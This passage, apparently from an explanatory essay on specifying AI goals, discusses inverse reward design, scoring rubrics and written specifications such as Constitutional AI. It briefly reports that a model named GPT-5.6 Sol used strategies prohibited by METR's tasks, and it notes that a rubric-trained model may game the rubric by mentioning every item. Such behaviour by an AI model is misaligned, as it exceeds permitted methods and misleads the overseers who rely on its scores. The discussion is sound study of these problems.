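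Two follow-up papers get more information from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks her to choose between reward functions and selects the questions whose answers would give it the most information. This did substantially better than the original method in the paper's test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets her write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them, so she doesn't have to find one formula that works in every environment. Both methods still depend on someone thinking of the right environments. If none of them contains lava, the designer's answers may give the system no information about it.

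### Rubrics and written specifications

Developers of language models now often write down what they want in ordinary language. They have to state a goal for situations they haven't seen, which is the same problem inverse reward design addresses, but they don't usually infer a hidden reward from the text as that method would.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. For the question about burns, it might give 5 points for advising the user to cool the burn under running water, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and 2 for clear writing. A person or a language model checks each criterion and adds up the points, so a long, vague answer gains little from its length. A rubric also scores separately the qualities that a single comparison combines. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, 20.8% of the answers that people rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic,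 a conflict that one overall preference would not show.

The developer still has to choose the weights, which can determine which answer scores highest, just as the weights on cost and chronic conditions determined which patient got a place. Wu and colleagues trained on a dataset that gives each answer five scores, and took their weights from the researchers who had built it. A rubric also gives no credit for anything its writer forgot, and a language model trained on it may learn to mention every item even when doing so doesn't help the user. A rubric therefore needs the same checks of construct validity as any other target.

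A written specification sets out general principles for a model's behaviour instead of criteria for one prompt. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model on a list of such principles. A specification gives every grader the same instructions, and outsiders can object to a principle before anyone trains on it. Ali and colleagues argue that Constitutional AI bypasses human disagreement and that fixing the principles in advance risks imposing a narrow set of values. A company could let more people help write the principles, but it would still need a rule for settling disputes.

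A model can break a written rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used some strategies that METR's tasks prohibited. A rule affects training only if the grader detects violations, so the developer also needs a target that measures compliance.

Specifications also leave out cases their writers did not consider. Suppose a company writes "answer medical questions fully" with adults in mind, and a twelve-year-old asks how many painkillers she can take. A model that applies the instruction literally would give the adult dose. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests recording which users and situations the writers considered, so that a model can recognise other cases and respond more cautiously, for instance by asking the child to get an adult.
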